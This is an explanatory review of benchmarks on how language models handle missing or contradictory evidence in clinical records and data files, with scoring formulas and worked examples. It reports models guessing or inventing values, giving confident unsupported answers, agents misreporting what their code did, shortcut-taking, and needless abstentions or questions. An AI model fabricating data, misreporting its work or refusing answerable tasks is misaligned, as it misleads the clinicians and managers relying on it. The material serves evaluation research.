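Watanabe and colleagues chose 16 scoring systems from clinical practice, and a physician wrote 94 short case descriptions for them. Of these descriptions, 32 were complete, 30 had gaps but still gave enough information to decide, and 32 did not give enough. Eight models had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". Each model first had to explain the scoring systems, and the researchers tested it only on those it explained correctly, so that ignorance of the rules could not explain its mistakes.

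They used three prompts. The basic one asked only for a verdict, and the second also told the model to think step by step. The third added a dramatic warning that mistakes could do extreme harm and would send the user to prison, and told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure.

With the basic prompt, the models were right on 93% to 100% of complete cases and 80% to 100% of determinable cases with gaps. On cases that were not determinable, they ranged from 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or 3 cases out of 28, to 64% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The published percentages give these totals for all eight models:

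| Prompt | Errors on complete cases (of 226) | Errors on determinable cases with gaps (of 214) | Errors on undeterminable cases (of 226) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 5 | 24 | 126 |
| Step by step | 2 | 21 | 102 |
| Step by step, with warning | 3 | 29 | 82 |

Watanabe and colleagues classified the 125 errors made with the step-by-step prompt. In 102 (81.6%), the model assumed a value for a missing item and based its verdict on it. In another 18 (14.4%), it treated the gap as decisive, either by abstaining or by choosing the more severe verdict as a precaution. Watanabe and colleagues report that the 125 errors came from 333 answers, but the case counts they list for each model add up to 666.

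Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced one of the assumed values, in a case of acute pancreatitis. The Glasgow-Imrie score has eight items, and three or more abnormal results indicate severe disease. The patient had four normal results and four missing ones, so the score could be anything from 0 to 4. The model answered "Not met", with the explanation that severe disease would require at least three of the four missing results to be abnormal, which was unlikely given the normal ones.

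Its arithmetic was correct, and its guess may have been good. If each missing result had an independent 20% chance of being abnormal, the chance of three or more of the four being abnormal would be 2.7%. At 40% each, it would be 18%, and the true figure could be higher because severe pancreatitis tends to disturb several of these values together. The record gives no basis for choosing between these figures. A doctor who sees "Not met" has no reason to order the four tests.

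GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with a newborn's Apgar score, which gives up to two points for each of five signs and counts 7 or more as normal. The four recorded signs came to 7 points, so the missing one, muscle tone, could only raise the total. The model scored all four signs correctly but answered "Unable to determine" because the fifth was missing.

The warning made the models more cautious in general but not much better at telling determinable cases from undeterminable ones. Compared with the step-by-step prompt alone, it prevented 20 premature verdicts and added 8 errors on determinable cases. The trade-off was clearest in Llama 4 Maverick, whose accuracy rose from 73% to 86% on undeterminable cases and fell from 81% to 62% on determinable ones.

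Watanabe and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that fewer premature verdicts inevitably mean more unnecessary abstention. With the warning, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 50% to 67% on undeterminable cases and still answered every determinable one correctly. Across the models, both kinds of error were also slightly rarer with the step-by-step prompt than with the basic one, although GPT-5.2 accounts for more than half of the improvement on undeterminable cases. The evidence for a general trade-off is a moderate correlation (−0.45) across 24 combinations of model and prompt, which are not independent because each model appears three times.

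Asking a model to check its own answer in a separate session did not help. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.2 approved 18 of its 28 answers to undeterminable cases, and only 2 of those 18 were right.

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and each saw at most 94 invented cases. The researchers did not test doctors, reasoning that the right answer follows from the rules. The results therefore show that models make these errors, but not whether they make more of them than a busy clinician would.

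### Two kinds of "indeterminate" in real hospital records

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can recognise when a patient's record in the hospital database MIMIC-IV does not settle a question. Clinicians helped write 25 scenarios of the kind that hospital auditors deal with, and the researchers applied each to 30 patients, making 750 cases. The systems had to search the patient's record themselves, using tools that logged every step. They could answer "Yes", "No" or one of two indeterminate verdicts, one for a lack of data and one for medical ambiguity.

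In one scenario, the question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The sign is a creatinine level at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's usual level, or at least 1.5 times that level.

| Verdict | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|
| Yes | A usual level and at least one value in the 48 hours that is high enough |
| No | A usual level and at least two values in the 48 hours, none of them high enough |
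| Lack of data | No usual level, or too few values after the scan |
| Medically ambiguous | Long-term dialysis, or earlier values that fluctuate too much to give a usual level |

One high value is enough for a "Yes", but neither one normal value nor two can rule out a later peak. Requiring two normal values is a convention, and testers need such conventions wherever they cannot calculate the lowest and highest possible results.

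The two indeterminate verdicts call for different responses. Chatrath and colleagues explain that more evidence could resolve the first kind of case, while the second remains ambiguous even after a complete review. A hospital could look for the missing result in the first case and ask a specialist in the second. A test with a single "unknown" option would not show whether a system can tell which response is needed.

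The 16 systems were right in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Chatrath and colleagues also counted how often a right verdict came from an investigation without any prohibited shortcut, such as inferring an event from a billing code alone or treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. By this measure, scores were 4.8 to 14.8 points lower. These are the results for five of the systems:

| System | Accuracy | Accuracy without shortcuts | Definite verdicts on unsettled cases | Indeterminate verdicts on settled cases | Indeterminate verdicts in total |
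|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% | 138 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% | 165 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 11.2% | 185 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.7% | 58.3% | 52.0% | 7.8% | 119 |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 10.5% | 130 |

Chatrath and colleagues call the two error rates over-commitment and over-abstention:

over-commitment = definite verdicts on unsettled cases ÷ all unsettled cases

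over-abstention = indeterminate verdicts on settled cases ÷ all settled cases

All 16 systems had a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention, and the researchers conclude that every system abstains too rarely. But the published rates correspond to 150 unsettled and 600 settled cases, so a perfect system would have returned 150 indeterminate verdicts. Seven of the 16 systems returned more than that, according to the totals in the last column. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave a definite verdict in 32 unsettled cases and abstained in 67 settled ones.

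In a smaller set of 148 cases, 53 of them unsettled, all 16 systems abstained too rarely. Whether a system abstains too rarely overall therefore depends on how many unsettled cases the set contains. In both sets, every system gave a definite answer to at least a fifth of the questions that the record could not settle. Depending on the system, between 33% and 54% of abstentions ("lack of data" verdicts) were also wrong.

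One case involved a patient with cirrhosis who was confused because of liver failure and had fluid in the abdomen. The systems had to confirm or rule out the usual triggers of such confusion, including infection of the fluid. Nobody had sampled the fluid, so the right verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen systems gave a definite verdict, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%, and seven of them claimed that infection had been excluded. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that an important check was missing but still answered "No".

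The three systems that correctly abstained would have received full marks if only verdicts were scored, even though they met none of the criteria for a sound investigation. They stated confidence of 0%, 50% and 95%, and their reports gave readers no good reason to trust the abstention.

Running a system again doesn't reliably expose such errors. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on the 148 cases, and in 13.5% to 20.9% of cases a system gave the same wrong verdict every time.

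The reference verdicts are uncertain. Three AI systems applied the full written criteria to each case, and the majority verdict became the reference. The systems were unanimous in 556 cases and split two to one in 183, and clinicians decided the remaining 11. When clinicians checked a sample, they agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but with only 18 of the 24 split ones. If a quarter of all the split verdicts are wrong, that is about 46 cases, or 6% of the test. The clinicians worked from the AI systems' reports and did not search the records themselves, so they could have missed evidence that all three systems overlooked. GPT-5.5, which has the highest accuracy, was one of the three systems that set the reference verdicts, so its narrow lead over Claude Opus 5 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

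### Coverage and the error rate among answered cases

When a system can abstain, a single accuracy figure hides how it reached its score. Two measures describe the trade:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

selective error = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

Suppose three systems process 100 records, of which 80 settle the question and 20 do not. A definite answer on any of those 20 counts as wrong.

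| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 74 | 26 | 0 | 100% | 26% |
| Y | 72 | 8 | 20 | 80% | 10% |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 0% |

System Z makes no errors because it answers only the easiest half of the settled questions, which leaves staff to handle the other 60 records. System Y's coverage of 80% matches the number of settled questions, but coverage doesn't show which questions it answered. If 5 of its 20 abstentions were on settled questions, it must have answered 5 unsettled ones. Testers who know which questions are settled should therefore also report over-commitment and over-abstention. In this case, system Y's over-commitment rate is 25% (5 of 20 unsettled questions) and its over-abstention rate is 6% (5 of 80 settled questions).

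Testers can also count a justified abstention as a right answer, as Chatrath and colleagues did. System Y would then score 87, system X 74 and system Z 60. A system that abstained every time would score 20.

### Deciding, asking or passing the case on

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models abstain from a diagnosis in two ways, by asking for a missing fact or by deferring to a clinician. They took 50 invented patients from a public collection and presented each one with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the facts revealed, which made 200 situations. The model was not told how much was hidden. If it asked, it chose one hidden item, received the answer and then had to diagnose or defer.

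Three models given the same facts did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200 situations. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in half of the 50 situations in which it already had everything it needed. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers turned off GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning and left the other two on their default settings.

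Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. The counts below follow from their published figures:

| Options | Diagnoses given | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 137 | 105 | 32 | 68.5% | 23.4% |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 108 | 78 | 30 | 54.0% | 27.8% |

With the extra options, Qwen's coverage fell and its selective error rose, although a system that answers fewer cases should normally be wrong less often on those it does answer. Of its 32 wrong diagnoses, 13 became referrals and only one became a right diagnosis. Qwen also lost 43 of its 105 right diagnoses, but 15 of the cases in which it had previously abstained now ended in a right diagnosis.

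The questions Qwen chose were not clearly better than random ones. It diagnosed 43.8% of cases correctly after a question it chose and 38.1% after a random one, a difference within the margin of error. It gave a diagnosis more often after its own question (67.6% of cases against 57.1%), but this difference was also inconclusive. When it gave a diagnosis, it was right about as often in both conditions.

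Yang and Wu acknowledge that nobody had established which action was best in each situation. Some of the 43 lost diagnoses may have been lucky guesses, and a careful doctor would also have deferred in those cases. Testers could establish the best action for questions with explicit rules. In Clara's case, the right action is to ask whether she has had a stroke, and any other question would be useless. In Anna's case, no question is necessary. A test built from such cases could score both whether the system asks a question and which question it asks.

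### When is a blank answer a mistake?

Some systems fill in forms and can abstain on each field separately. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on photographs of 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. Two people had transcribed each prescription and marked every field as clear, partly legible, blurred or absent.

If a field is not on the page, the right response is to leave it blank, and any value counts as invented. If it is blurred or partly legible, a person has managed to read it, so a blank counts as a miss. Somil and colleagues call these difficult but readable entries hard fields, and score them in two ways:

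delivered score = credit earned on hard fields ÷ all hard fields

attempted score = credit earned on hard fields ÷ hard fields answered

The delivered score equals the attempted score multiplied by the share of hard fields that the model tried to read. A near miss can earn partial credit, except in fields where an error could affect patient safety.

| Model | Hard fields tried | Attempted score | Delivered score | Absent fields left blank |
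|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 63.3% | 51.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 77.8% | 63.3% | 49.2% | 92.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 75.8% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.1% | 57.9% | 46.4% | 79.3% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 has the highest attempted score, by a tiny margin, but only the third-highest delivered score. It skipped more hard fields than any other system, and if it would have misread those fields, its attempted score is based on an easier set of fields. Somil and colleagues therefore treat the delivered score as the main result.

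The delivered score also has a weakness, because it gives zero to both a blank and a wrong answer. A pharmacist who finds the dose missing can phone the clinic, but one who is given 500 when the doctor wrote 50 may hand over the wrong amount. The benchmark counts invented content separately, but that count covers things like drugs that are not on the page, not misread doses. Someone choosing a model for a pharmacy would also want to know how many hard fields it filled in wrongly.

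### Why giving nothing for "unknown" rewards guessing

The same weakness affects most tests of language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth can give partial credit, but may rate an admission of ignorance below an answer with invented details. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

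Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores higher on average, even if p is 1%. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss earns half a point on average.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average result of answering is:

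p − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, testers set the penalty at:

k = t ÷ (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. The paper lists a penalty of 2 points at 75%, but its formula gives 3.

The size of the penalty can decide which system wins. These are the points for the three invented systems above, with zero for each abstention:

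| Confidence threshold | Penalty per wrong answer | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 74 | 72 | 40 |
| 50% | 1 | 48 | 64 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | −4 | 48 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | −160 | 0 | 40 |

System X, which never abstains, scores highest when mistakes carry no penalty. System Y scores highest at the two middle penalties, and system Z does when mistakes are heavily penalized. Developers who compare their models on tests without a penalty will therefore prefer system X, even if system Y or Z would serve their customers better.

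Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. A model can then adjust how often it answers, and testers can check whether it does so by repeating the test with different thresholds. Without a stated penalty, frequent abstention and frequent guessing may both be reasonable, depending on how serious a mistake is assumed to be. Kalai and colleagues also want penalties in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate test of abstention has little influence if all the others reward guessing. The right threshold for a particular use depends on how much harm errors and abstentions would do there, so it should be considered as part of the decision on deployment.

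The argument shows what these benchmarks reward, but not how much of models' guessing results from those rewards. Models in ClinDet-Bench could choose "Unable to determine" as one of three permitted answers, but still gave premature verdicts. Shi and colleagues' spreadsheet test gave full credit for justified refusals, but models rarely refused. Changing how a finished model's test is scored reveals its guesses, but to reduce them, developers would have to train or choose models using the new scores.

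### Settled, or merely likely?

A confidence threshold and a determinability test can score the same answer differently. Suppose 95% of patients like Clara have never had a stroke. A model that calls such patients low-risk will be right 95% of the time, so with a threshold of 90% it should answer. In ClinDet-Bench, the same answer would count as an error, because the record doesn't rule out a stroke.

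Determinability is the better standard when the question is what the record establishes, as in an audit or a check on whether a patient meets the criteria for a treatment. It also lets testers score answers when nobody can recover the missing value. But it can be too strict for decisions that cannot wait. An emergency doctor often has to act on what is likely, and a system that abstained whenever it could not rule out a remote possibility would be little use to her.

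A confidence threshold suits such decisions, but to use one, testers need the true outcome for at least a sample of cases. The probabilities must also be accurate where the system is used. At a hospital with poorer records, a blank stroke field may be weaker evidence that the patient has not had a stroke.

A threshold on a model's stated confidence is useful only if that confidence tracks how often the model is right. In CliniCARE-Bench, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from under 5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 26 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The three Gemini systems gave only a few different confidence values, so a threshold could hardly separate their good answers from their bad ones.

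Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, use a measure that focuses on the most misleading errors:

unsafe confident error rate = wrong answers with confidence at or above a set level ÷ all cases

If a model answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong and states at least 90% confidence in 12 of those wrong answers, its confident-error rate at the 90% level is 12%. Because the rate is a share of all cases, a model can lower it by abstaining, so it needs to appear next to coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

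One of their experiments also shows that a test of missing information can easily measure something else. They took 500 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the right option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted a model as hallucinating if it picked any other option. But the case description was still complete, so a doctor could work out the answer and see that it was not on the list. "None of these" would have been the accurate response. To test whether a model detects missing evidence, testers have to remove the evidence from the record and leave the answer options as they were, with "cannot be determined" among them.

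## What goes wrong when AI agents analyse broken tables and scattered files?

Language models now often analyse data as agents that open files, write and run code, read the output and decide what to do next. Running code reduces arithmetic errors, but code can run without an error message even when the data don't support the calculation. In an example from *Fail Loudly* (2026), an agent combined two top-five rankings without a key for matching their rows and produced a tidy table of 25 rows with the wrong entries side by side. The agent's account of its work may not reveal such a mistake. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can write that it excluded trial accounts when the query it ran included them.

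### When to stop and when to carry on

TrustDABench, the spreadsheet test by Shi and colleagues, places two demands on an agent. It must stop when the files no longer contain the evidence for an answer, and it must still find the right answer when the same evidence is arranged differently. The researchers took answerable questions from two existing tests, one made mostly of Excel workbooks and the other of plain-text tables, and applied 19 kinds of edit. After checking, they had 2,340 items, of which 1,205 no longer have an answer and 1,135 still do. These are some of the edits:

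| Edit | Items | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Take away a field that the question needs | 396 | Decline or ask for the field |
| Blank out values that the question needs | 282 | Decline or ask for the values |
| Give two different columns the same heading | 208 | Ask which column to use |
| Add a second, conflicting value for the same fact | 148 | Ask which value is right |
| Remove one of several files | 32 | Ask for the file |
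| Shuffle the rows | 102 | Same answer as before |
| Split or merge the sheets of a workbook | 64 | Same answer as before |
| Add rows marked as totals, samples or checks | 64 | Same answer as before |

The refusal score is the average credit on the unanswerable items, with half a point for a warning followed by a guess. For the other items, the measure is how often a harmless edit breaks an answer:

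breakage rate = wrong answers after an edit ÷ edited versions of questions the model first got right

If a model solves 80 of 100 questions and then gets 8 of those 80 wrong after an edit, its breakage rate is 10%.

| Model | Refusal score (higher is better) | Breakage rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.21% | 13.23% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.92% | 11.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.58% | 9.10% |
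| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.16% | 13.17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.10% | 10.56% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.50% | 36.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.98% | 12.04% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.04% | 16.79% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first at refusing but only sixth of eight at withstanding harmless edits. Claude Sonnet 5 ranks third at refusing and first at withstanding harmless edits. A buyer who tested only one of these abilities could easily pick the wrong model for a job that needs the other.

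Even GPT-5.5 gave no valid refusal on about two thirds of the unanswerable items. Shi and colleagues examined 3,695 such failures, from all eight models, on the items made mostly from Excel workbooks. The model gave an unsupported answer without warning in 74.8% of these failures, or about 61% of all responses to those items. In the remaining failures, the model noticed the gap but continued anyway, used up its analysis steps, or returned nothing usable.

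### The deleted "Total Score" column

One workbook contains performance ratings for 619 outsourced workers. The task is to find the average total score and the shares of high and low performers. Shi and colleagues deleted the "Total Score" column and left four columns called "Dimension Score 1" to "Dimension Score 4".

One of Google's Gemini models searched the workbook and found that no sheet, hidden column or heading contained a total score. It then created one by averaging the four dimension scores, because the range for high performers and the scale of the dimension scores both ended at 5. But a shared scale doesn't show how the company calculates the total. The company might weight the dimensions unequally or include something else.

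The model reported an average of 3.16, with 16.16% high performers and 38.77% low performers. A second test case uses the same workbook with the column still in place. It shows that the true average was either 3.93 or 3.96 and that at least 58% of the workers were high performers. Using its invented formula, the model therefore counted 100 high performers when there were at least 362. The figures looked precise, and a manager deciding on contract renewals would have had no reason to doubt them. The model should have said that the total score was missing and asked for the column or the formula.

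### Contradictions and empty results

Models detected missing information far more often than contradictory information. Across all eight models, the refusal score was 16.49% for deletions and 0.46% (about 13 of a possible 2,848 points) for conflicts.

The likely reason is that a missing column often makes code fail, whereas code runs normally on two conflicting values. In a ledger of kitchen range hoods, the researchers added a second row for the same model and barcode range, with a quantity of 25 where the original had 43. The correct total was therefore either 1,151 or 1,133, but Claude Sonnet 5 counted both rows and reported 1,176.

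Agents sometimes notice a conflict in the data but still handle it badly. In the second case based on the staff workbook, two columns had the heading "Total Score". GPT-5.5 compared them and found that they differed in 399 rows. Its software had automatically added ".1" to the second heading to tell the columns apart, and the model assumed the one without the suffix was the real total. It reported 58.48% high performers and didn't mention that the other column would have given 69.79%.

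Agents also treat "nothing found" as "none exist". The correct answer to one question, about how many people appeared on two lists, was 30. After the researchers removed one of the files, Qwen3.6 27B detected that it was missing but still answered "0".

Agents can make a similar mistake when an outside database doesn't recognise their search term and returns an empty list instead of an error. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined 94 runs that ended with such a list. The agents tried another term in 11 of them and never recovered the data. In 28% of the runs they stated without any caveat that there were no matches, and in 12% they made up a figure. Most responses included some caution, so agents fail less uniformly here than they do with contradictory spreadsheets.

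### Harmless changes that break an answer

Of the edits that should not change the answer, adding rows clearly marked as something other than data did the most damage for every model. Suppose someone adds a row marked "Total" with $80 to the four known fares in the taxi table. The average fare is still $20, but a program that treats the total as a fifth fare gets $32. For seven of the eight models, the next most damaging edit was reorganising a workbook's sheets. Shuffling rows or columns did much less damage.

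The breakage rate includes only questions that the model solved the first time, so some of the breakage may be chance variation between runs. The hardest group of edits, which includes the added total rows, broke answers 2.82 times as often as the mildest group. If all the failures in the mildest group were due to chance, chance could also explain about a third of the failures in the hardest group.

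The breakage rate also excludes questions the model failed or refused before they were edited, so a buyer needs the model's accuracy on the unedited questions too.

### How far to trust these scores

A language model graded the refusals, and Shi and colleagues report no comparison with human graders. The grader gave no credit to a refusal if its reason differed from the official one. Gaps of two or three points between models may therefore mean little. But grading errors could explain the gap between deletions and conflicts only if the grader had missed about 97% of the valid refusals on conflicts.

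The way the items were built may have favoured GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 screened them, which could help GPT-5.5 if models from the same developer tend to detect the same faults. The experts who voted on the items could also see what each edit was meant to do, which makes a fault look more obvious than it would to an analyst opening the file for the first time.

The deletions and conflicts are also harsher than many real ones. A real duplicate often has a date or a source that shows which value is newer, and a colleague may know where a missing column went. Shi and colleagues excluded items with a reliable way to recover the answer, so their test complements RADAR, where the analyst can usually repair or drop the faulty rows. Models in the test rarely stopped when they should have, but the scores can't be used to estimate how often this happens in an ordinary office. Warning models about such faults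 in the prompt raised the refusal scores, especially for stronger models, but the scores remained low.

All eight models predate GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. The evidence on the three newer models comes from tests that are hard in a different way, because the answer exists but the agent has to piece it together.

### Right tables, wrong calculations

Every question in the Data Agent Benchmark has an answer, but the data are spread over at least two databases. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies that were building data agents and used 17 public datasets to recreate the problems the companies described. One table might call a book "bid_123" and another "bref_123". Contract values appear as 1500000, as 1.5M or in words. Some facts that once had their own column are now in the middle of a sentence.

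GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the 104 questions correctly on an average attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. Ma and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by cause, leaving out runs that ended in technical errors:

| Cause | Share of wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty execution | 57% | A search for a year of publication picks up part of the book's ISBN |
| Wrong plan | 31% | Averaging each book's average rating instead of all the ratings |
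| Wrong data | 11% | Looking for a book's language in the wrong column |
| No real attempt | 1% | Refusing without opening the data |

Averaging averages is an easy mistake to overlook. If one book has a single five-star review and another has nine three-star reviews, the average of the two books' average ratings is 4.0, but the average of all ten reviews is 3.2.

Most of the execution errors that Ma and colleagues describe involve text. Agents nearly always extracted facts with regular expressions, which are fixed search patterns. One agent mislabelled patients' sex because its pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". No agent solved any of the patent questions, where dates take forms such as "March the 18th, 2019" that the patterns didn't cover.

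A language model assigned these causes too. When one of the researchers checked 30 cases, 20 labels matched exactly and 7 were wrong. A second model attributed 44% of failures to execution and 42% to planning, so it is unclear whether either is much more common than the other. Choosing the wrong data was a minor cause in both models' labels. *DataSpace* (2026) reports a similar pattern for xAI's Grok 4.5, where only 3 of 136 failures came from choosing the wrong source. In 60 of the 136, the agent computed what it needed but added or left out columns in the final table.

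Telling agents about the faults had a mixed effect. In data on US government contracts, characters in the award numbers had been swapped, for example 0 for O. Without a hint, agents never discovered the swaps, checked much less and returned wrong answers. For another question, a hint about faulty identifiers led an agent to abandon a correct answer. On average, removing the hints changed accuracy by no more than four points.

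The 57% may also be too high, because the scoring programs check only whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the response. An agent asked to list certain books would pass if it named every book in the database.

### Correct rows that hide missing ones

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes 70 tasks written by professionals in 13 fields, each about one workbook or plain-text table. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for the task, and there are 11 on average. In 39 of the tasks, the answer must include every member of a set and nothing else.

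In one request about rental properties, the user wants a table of all tenancies in which either a discount is about to end or the tenant can soon use a break clause to end the lease early. Nine qualify. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 listed the six with discounts and left out the three that qualify only because of a break clause. Those clauses are on a separate sheet, where a filter hides one of them.

Two standard measures describe the result:

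precision = correct items listed ÷ all items listed = 6 ÷ 6 = 100%

recall = correct items listed ÷ all items that qualify = 6 ÷ 9 = 67%

A manager who checked the table row by row would find no mistakes and might conclude that it was reliable. To find the missing leases, she would have to search the workbook herself, which is the work she had delegated. Spot checks of an agent's output can therefore measure precision but not recall.

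OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the same kind of error with a medical data dictionary, correctly giving three of the codes for housebound patients but omitting the other five. In another workbook, it recommended two products for release and stated that the file didn't include who was handling a pending certification. That information was on another sheet, which showed that only one product was cleared. This is the reverse of the "Total Score" failure, because the agent reported information as missing when it was in the file.

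These omissions seem to conflict with the finding that agents usually choose the right data, but the difference may be due to the files. A database lists its tables and columns on request, whereas a workbook can hold the decisive fact in a comment, a hidden row or a pasted picture. Of the 70 requests, 58 never mention a tab or sheet. But Garre and colleagues analysed only four failed attempts in detail, so they don't show what share of failures are omissions.

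Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) covers much larger collections. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated office projects with nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. When the test launched in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models often missed relevant files or handed in unusable work. Stronger models more often overlooked some requirements, including those hidden across files.

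The stronger models passed about 55% of the criteria that needed only the written instructions, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Scattered information therefore makes the work harder, but these models also failed about 45% of the criteria that required no searching. The 3% figure is low partly because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. A model that met each of 20 independent criteria 90% of the time would meet all 20 in only about 12% of tasks.

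Newer models have since moved to the top of the ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page. In December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with a rating of 1811, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796. These ratings combine accuracy with comparisons of analysis and presentation, so they can't be converted into the share of tasks a model completed without an omission.

### Tests built from known failures

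Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on GDP.xlsx, passing 38.3% of attempts, and the median for the 20 configurations tested was 19.3%. Like results on cases drawn from incident reports, these figures don't show how often agents succeed at ordinary work, because each author started from a type of work that AI models had already failed at.

Suppose a model handles 800 of an office's 1,000 requests correctly, and testers build a test from the 200 it got wrong. A newer model that solves the original 800 and 38% of those 200 would score 38% on the test but get 876 of the office's 1,000 requests right.

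This kind of selection can also exaggerate progress. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but if the authors chose tasks they had seen models of the older generation fail, part of that gap comes from the selection. The test is still useful for finding weaknesses and for comparing models released after the tasks were written.

Other tests filter their questions less heavily. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) dropped questions on which four models gave the same answer, about 6% of the total. Even if all those answers were right, putting the questions back would raise a score of 50% to only 53%.

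### A contract review that read only the first pages

A model may receive a truncated record even when the archive holds the complete one. In June 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported on an AI tool that a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency had built to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He finished the first version on his second day.

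The program passed only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words, to the model. The experts ProPublica consulted said these opening pages contain little detail about the work. By then, OpenAI's models could accept inputs more than 50 times as long, but the engineer said he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract.

One AI tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. At that value, the contracts would have totalled more than $37 billion. Counting repeated values, which also helps find common placeholders, would have exposed the error. The correct amounts were available in a public database.

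For one contract, the model entered "not found" in every field and still marked the contract for cancellation. It assumed the work was administrative because nothing showed that it involved patient care. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

The cut-off text doesn't explain every mistake. The instructions exempted "direct patient care" without properly defining it, and the model flagged internet service for the department's offices as unnecessary. Running the same model on the full documents with the same instructions would have shown how many errors came from the missing pages.

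It is also unclear how much harm the tool did. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. The engineer said that staff corrected the wrong amounts and that people reviewed every contract before cancellation. The department said its employees reviewed contracts multiple times. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the department's lists of cancelled contracts were incomplete, according to members of Congress cited in a later ProPublica report.

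### Matching tests to failures

Each of these failures calls for its own kind of test case:

| Failure | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The agent invents a substitute for missing data | Delete a necessary column and every other source of it, and check whether the agent asks for it |
| It overlooks a contradiction | Add a second value for the same fact, with nothing to show which is right |
| It reports "none" when a file or search result is missing | Remove a file, or use a search term that the database doesn't recognise |
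| It counts totals as data | Add a row marked as a total and check that the answer stays the same |
| It plans or carries out the calculation wrongly | Use questions with known answers and inspect the code as well as the result |
| It leaves out items that qualify | Spread them over several sheets or files and score against the full list |
| It reports a gap that doesn't exist | Put the missing fact in a comment, a picture or another sheet |
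| It judges a document by its opening pages | Put the decisive passage near the end and compare with a version that has it at the start |

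## How well do language models cope with noisy text, and whose records are noisiest?

Language models usually cope well with misspelt words and less well with missing ones. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, gave three models three tasks: judging the sentiment of a tweet, sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, and answering questions about a medical note. The models were an OpenAI GPT model, Meta's Llama, and BlueBERT, a smaller, older model for medical text that Joshi did not test on the question task. Joshi added typing errors, swapped words for homophones (words that sound alike, such as "heal" and "heel"), or removed words, each at three levels of severity. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons (56%) and fell by more than half in 15.

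The 270 comparisons include the same tests several times over, once for each measure of performance. There were 72 distinct combinations of model, task, type of change and severity:

| Change to the text | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5–50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
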